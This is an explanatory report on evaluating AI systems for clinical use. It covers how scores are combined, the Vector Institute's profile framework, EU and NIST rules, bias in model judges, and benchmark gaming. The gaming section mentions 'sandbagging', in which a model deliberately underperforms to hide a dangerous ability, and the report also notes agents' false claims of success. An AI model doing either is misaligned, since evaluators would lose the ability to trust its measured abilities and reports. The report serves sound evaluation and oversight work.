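Putting scores on a common scale doesn't make them comparable. Reynolds points out that an increase of 0.05 may mean different amounts of improvement on two tests, even if both run from 0 to 1. When accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95, half the errors disappear, while the same rise in a speed score might save a second. A higher score can also be better on one test and worse on another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a total combined from three refusal tests without first aligning their directions. The tests had an average correlation of −0.18, so it is unclear what a higher total would mean.

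Averaging causes a different problem. Suppose a system scores 4 out of 4 on seven qualities and 0 on safety. Its mean is

(7 × 4 + 0)/8 = 3.5

A system with four 4s and four 3s has the same mean and no serious weakness. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, as a short proof in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shows. On a scale from 0 to 1, a system with a zero for safety and full marks on everything else scores 1 − w, where w is the weight of safety. It beats any system that scores less than 1 − w on every quality, including safety. With a weight of 1/8, it beats a system that scores 0.85 throughout. Raising the weight to 0.9 reduces the problem, but the unsafe system still beats any system that scores below 0.1 throughout.

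The geometric mean is another way to combine scores. It multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, so a score near zero pulls the result down, as *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) explains.

| Rule | Seven 4s, safety 0 | Seven 4s, safety 1 | 3 on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean of the other seven, with safety separate | 4 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
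| Pass only if every score is at least 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The geometric mean falls to zero if any score is zero, but a score of 1 barely lowers it. Using the lowest score as the overall result exposes both, but it can give the same result to a system with one weakness and a system that is weak at everything.

Rabanser and colleagues, in the Princeton study, leave safety out of their average. In the example, this raises the average from 3.5 to 4, so it protects only readers who also check the safety score. That score can be misleading too. It weights a minor violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a severe one at 1, so an agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks and no harm in the rest scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, but don't say how safe an agent must be to begin with.

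*AgentAudit* (2026) describes a compromise in which the total score is a weighted average of ten components, out of 100, but cannot exceed 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. A small drop in one of these three scores can therefore cause a large drop in the total. With equal weights, a system that scores 100 on nine components and 30 on security gets 93, but if its security score falls to 29.9, its total falls to 30.

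*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts a task as trusted only if regrading confirms the result, the evidence supports the answer, the agent made no serious false claim and repeated runs agree. It does not combine these checks into a total score. Requiring a pass on every check can reject a sound system, because the checks can be wrong. If each of eight independent checks wrongly fails a sound system 5% of the time, the system will fail at least one check 34% of the time.

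*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) gives a philosophical reason for separate minimums: each condition guards against a different way for reliance to go wrong, so strength in one cannot compensate for serious failure in another. The empirical case is less clear-cut. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares ways of combining three grades for an audit of an AI agent. The lowest grade predicted the average fault-detection rate better than the mean grade did (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.78), but the two were almost equal in predicting the detection rate for the type of fault that the audit detected worst (0.69 and 0.68).

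The most defensible procedure is for the clinic to set minimums, reject any system that misses one, and then rank the rest by a weighted score. Averaging does little harm at that point because no remaining system has an unacceptable weakness.

### The Vector Institute's framework

Raza and colleagues, at the Vector Institute in Toronto, report a profile of eight dimensions and do not prescribe an overall score. An evaluator may compute a weighted total for a particular decision, but must declare and justify the weights before scoring. This stops a developer from choosing weights that suit its results.

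| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance on the task | Accuracy |
| Robustness | Stability under repetition and changed conditions | Recovery from errors |
| Safety | Harmful output or actions, misuse, privacy | Unsafe-action rate |
| Fairness | Differences between groups of people | Gap in accuracy |
| Transparency | Documentation, stated confidence, explanations | Calibration error |
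| Governance | Records that let outsiders check the system and its test | Share of test questions in the training data |
| Oversight | People's ability to understand, correct and stop the system | Confirmation before high-impact actions |
| Efficiency | Time, cost, computing power and energy | Cost per query |

The evaluator first scores each test in its usual units. The evaluator assesses the output of language models, the whole course of action of agents, and the relationship between media for multimodal models. A multimodal agent goes through both the agent and multimodal tracks.

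The second step converts each score into a band from 0 to 4. Raza and colleagues have six conversion rules, of which these two cover most of the measures:

| Band | Higher is better, such as accuracy | Lower is better, such as unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 4, excellent | 80% or more | Under 5% |
| 3, good | 60% to under 80% | 5% to under 10% |
| 2, adequate | 40% to under 60% | 10% to under 20% |
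| 1, below expectations | 20% to under 40% | 20% to under 40% |
| 0, unacceptable | Under 20% | 40% or more |

The other rules compare cost with the buyer's budget, compare quantities such as calibration error with a fixed maximum, check whether refusal or abstention rates are within a target range, and rank competing systems by quartile.

Every score has a bootstrap confidence interval. To compute one, the evaluator repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the test results, allowing repeats, and records how much the average varies. A score of 81% on 200 questions has an interval of roughly 76% to 86%, so the system could belong in band 3 or band 4. But if an agent took no unsafe actions in its trials, every new sample would also contain none and the interval would have zero width, so the clinic should use the rule of three instead.

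If no measure applies to a type of system, the evaluator marks the dimension "N/A" instead of giving it a zero. This avoids penalizing a chatbot that needs no stop button because it takes no actions. However, a buyer who overlooks the mark could assume the dimension was tested and no problems were found.

Three override rules take precedence over the ordinary bands:

- If at least 40% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data, its score is void and the ability it tested becomes N/A.
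- If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band is 0 and the evaluator flags it as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions.
- If an agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of high-impact or irreversible actions, its oversight band can be no higher than 1.

In the example with seven 4s, the profile would show the zero for safety. But averaging could still hide a low score within a dimension, because Raza and colleagues give no rule for combining several measures into one band. Suppose a model describes absent content in half its answers but produces no toxic text and refuses harmful requests at the target rate. Its bands for those three measures are 0, 4 and 4, and an evaluator who averaged them would give it 2.7 for safety. No override would apply, because the safety override concerns actions.

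The multimodal track covers visual question answering, captioning, reading printed text, speech recognition, object localization, and claims that the image doesn't support. To test robustness, the evaluator adds noise, blur, compression artifacts or misleading text at three levels of severity. It also withholds the image or the text, which amounts to a blind baseline. But Raza and colleagues list sensitivity to this loss as a sign of failure. A model that answered X-ray questions equally well without the X-rays would therefore look robust, even though the questions were probably just weak.

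A further layer evaluates the evaluation itself by checking whether each test measures what it should, whether repeated runs and different raters produce consistent results, whether training data included the test questions, and whether the report states its uncertainty. An independent reviewer also examines each submission, and other evaluators rerun 2% of submissions.

Interpretability falls mainly under transparency. The definition of that dimension includes explanations grounded in evidence, but its only measures of the system itself concern calibration. Even those become N/A if a commercial model doesn't expose its token probabilities and the evaluator has no procedure for asking about its confidence. Under safety, the "faithfulness rate" is the share of claims that a source document supports. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show whether an explanation reflects what produced the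 answer.

Autonomy has no dimension of its own. Task success counts as capability, unsafe actions as safety, and stopping, confirming and asking for help as oversight. The measure of help-seeking is crude, because an agent gets full marks when it asks for help at a rate between 10% and 30%. If only 5% of a clinic's cases need a question, an agent that asked in exactly those cases would fall below that range.

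Raza and colleagues report that version 1.0 of the framework still lacks working versions of the unsafe-action rate, the measure of unsupported claims about images, and self-consistency for single answers. However, a table legend gives a different explanation for the mark on the first two.

### What law and standards require

The EU AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The main one, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that these systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their use. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Providers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example with backup plans.

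These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A clinic's X-ray reader would probably fall in the second group, as a medical device. The amendment that postponed the dates came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

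The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly than this field does. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word refers to how well a system performs its intended task, not to the share of correct answers. Providers must justify their choice of metrics and report results for relevant groups of people. The Act does not specify which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on or what score is enough.

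Their example is software that detects melanoma. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower score may be acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave such judgements to providers. They see advantages in reporting metrics separately, but point out that somebody must still decide priorities when setting a threshold for each.

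In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its four functions are assigning responsibility within an organisation (govern), describing the system's context and risks (map), testing and monitoring the system (measure) and acting on the results (manage). The framework's list of trustworthy characteristics includes explainability and interpretability. Pan and colleagues describe a newer NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, which has four stages: stating the objectives, building an evaluation for the context, taking the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence.

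Raza and colleagues take their definition of trustworthiness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary. Under that definition, the relevant characteristics depend on the system and its context. Neither the definition nor NIST's four functions specifies how often a model used in a clinic may contradict itself, or how to test whether an explanation is faithful.

### Thresholds without evidence

Raza and colleagues offer no data to show that 80% accuracy is excellent, or that an agent becomes unsuitable when 20% of its actions are unsafe rather than 2%. Some of their thresholds give strange results. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of its steps is in the top band for that measure, but if violations are independent, it breaks at least one rule in 56% of 20-step tasks. An agent that confirms 80% of high-impact actions can get band 4 for oversight, while one that confirms 79% can get no more than band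 1. Operator, which asked for confirmation in about 92% of OpenAI's test cases, would be in the top band. Because the default target for refusing unsafe requests is 85% to 95%, a model that refused all of them would be outside the range for full marks.

Raza and colleagues measure an agent's consistency as "variance across runs", with 0.10 as the maximum. This could mean the variance on each task or the variance of the average score, and the choice can change an agent's band. Model B, which succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.9, has a variance of 0.09 on each task and would get band 1 at best. The variance of its average score over 200 tasks is 0.00045, which would put it in band 4.

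Raza and colleagues reply in part by calling the cut-offs defaults, and they list calibration for particular uses as future work. Fixed defaults also stop a developer from changing the cut-offs after seeing the results. A clinic can derive its own limit from the harm it will accept. If its agent makes 10,000 bookings a year that need approval and the clinic will tolerate five unapproved ones, the agent may skip at most 0.05% of confirmations. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets this limit takes about 6,000 trials without a failure.

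### Judges that overlook the image

Many of the measures in these frameworks depend on model judges, which can make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 multimodal models as judges. Each judge gave an answer a mark from 1 to 10, then marked it again after the researchers had removed or replaced the image, the question or both. If y is the first mark and y′ the second, the measure is

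deviation = the average of max(y − y′, 0)/(y − 1)

A value of 1 means the mark always fell to the minimum, and 0 means it never fell. The last column averages nine tests, including four in which the mark should stay the same.

| Judge | Black image | Question removed | Both | Unrelated image | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
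| o3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

With GPT-5.1 as judge, an answer that had scored 9 would typically lose only about 1.5 points when a black square replaced the image. A small drop after removing the question is less clearly a mistake, because a judge can often infer the question from the answer. All of these models have successors, which may be better judges.

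The average in the overall column is misleading. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would score 0 on the five tests where the mark should fall and 1 on the four where it should not, for an overall score of 0.44. GPT-5.1's 0.62 is therefore only 0.18 higher than a judge could score without reading the answers.

Some findings about judges are more encouraging. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no preference for longer answers among the judges in its text-only tests, but warns against assuming the same for multimodal judging. Evaluators can also correct for a judge's known errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building them into the estimate. In the simplest version, if a judge passes a share t of good answers and f of bad ones, the true share of good answers is

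p = (share that the judge passes − f)/(t − f)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (f = 0.2). If it passes 76% of all answers, 80% are good. If f is really 0.4, only 72% are good, which is in a lower band. The correction therefore needs error rates measured on a sample of the same kind of answers, checked by people. Raza and colleagues compare judges with people and test the judges for bias towards length, position and their own output. They should add a test in which the image is missing.

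### Scores that developers can game

Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to raise it without improving the product. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A high score can also be genuine but unrepresentative of what customers get. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI test. They also warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, for instance to hide a dangerous ability.

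Rankings based on people's votes have weaknesses too. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) uses data from LMArena, where people compare two models' replies, to show that strategic votes, entries and prompts can each change a model's rank substantially with few resources. Raza and colleagues' ranking by quarters can be manipulated in a similar way. A system ranked sixth out of 20 is in the second quarter and gets band 3. If its developer enters four weak models, the same system is sixth out of 24, which puts it in the top quarter and band 4.

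Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, and to manipulate one, voters need to recognise the model they want to help. Designers can also test a ranking before publishing it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats datasets as voters and models as candidates, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to rank first.

The safeguards in the Vector Institute's framework catch only some of this. A rerun can expose an invented score, but a model that has trained on the test questions will get the same high score again. The contamination check catches this only above a generous limit. If 39% of the questions were in the training data and a model gets all of those right and 70% of the others, it scores 82% and moves up from band 3 to band 4. Questions the developer has never seen are a better defence, and a clinic can write them from its own cases.

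### Whether the profile predicts anything

Nobody has yet shown that systems with better profiles do less harm in use. Raza and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies that compare profiles with outcomes. Such a study would need to show that the eight bands predict failures better than accuracy alone, which is a demanding test because many benchmark scores are closely correlated. It would also have to record the systems' errors before people corrected them, since human review can hide large differences between models.

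A framework can be useful before anyone has validated it as a predictor, because it shows which results are missing. A clinic that sees "N/A" beside safety knows what to ask the supplier. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, so the clinic would have to repeat the affected tests after each update, even if the profile had been validated.

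### What the frameworks cover and omit

The table compares the measures in these frameworks with those that the experiments and trials suggest a clinic would need.

| Quality | What current frameworks measure | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Calibration, and whether a source document supports the claims (Raza and colleagues) | Whether the explanation reflects what produced the answer; whether it mentions misleading cues planted in the image or text; whether it helps people catch errors |
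| Consistency | Variation between an agent's runs, and accuracy after rewording, tool faults and format changes (Rabanser and colleagues); accuracy on corrupted images (Raza and colleagues) | Whether the same content gets the same answer as text, image and sound; how often every version and attempt is correct; which errors are stable and which vary |
| Autonomous knowledge synthesis | Task success, tool use, error recovery, confirmation and requests for help (Raza and colleagues); support for answers and false claims of success (*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*) | Whether the agent prefers current sources to outdated ones; whether it notices that an image and a text conflict; whether its conclusion changes when the decisive image does; whether it asks for missing evidence when the likely harm exceeds the cost of asking |
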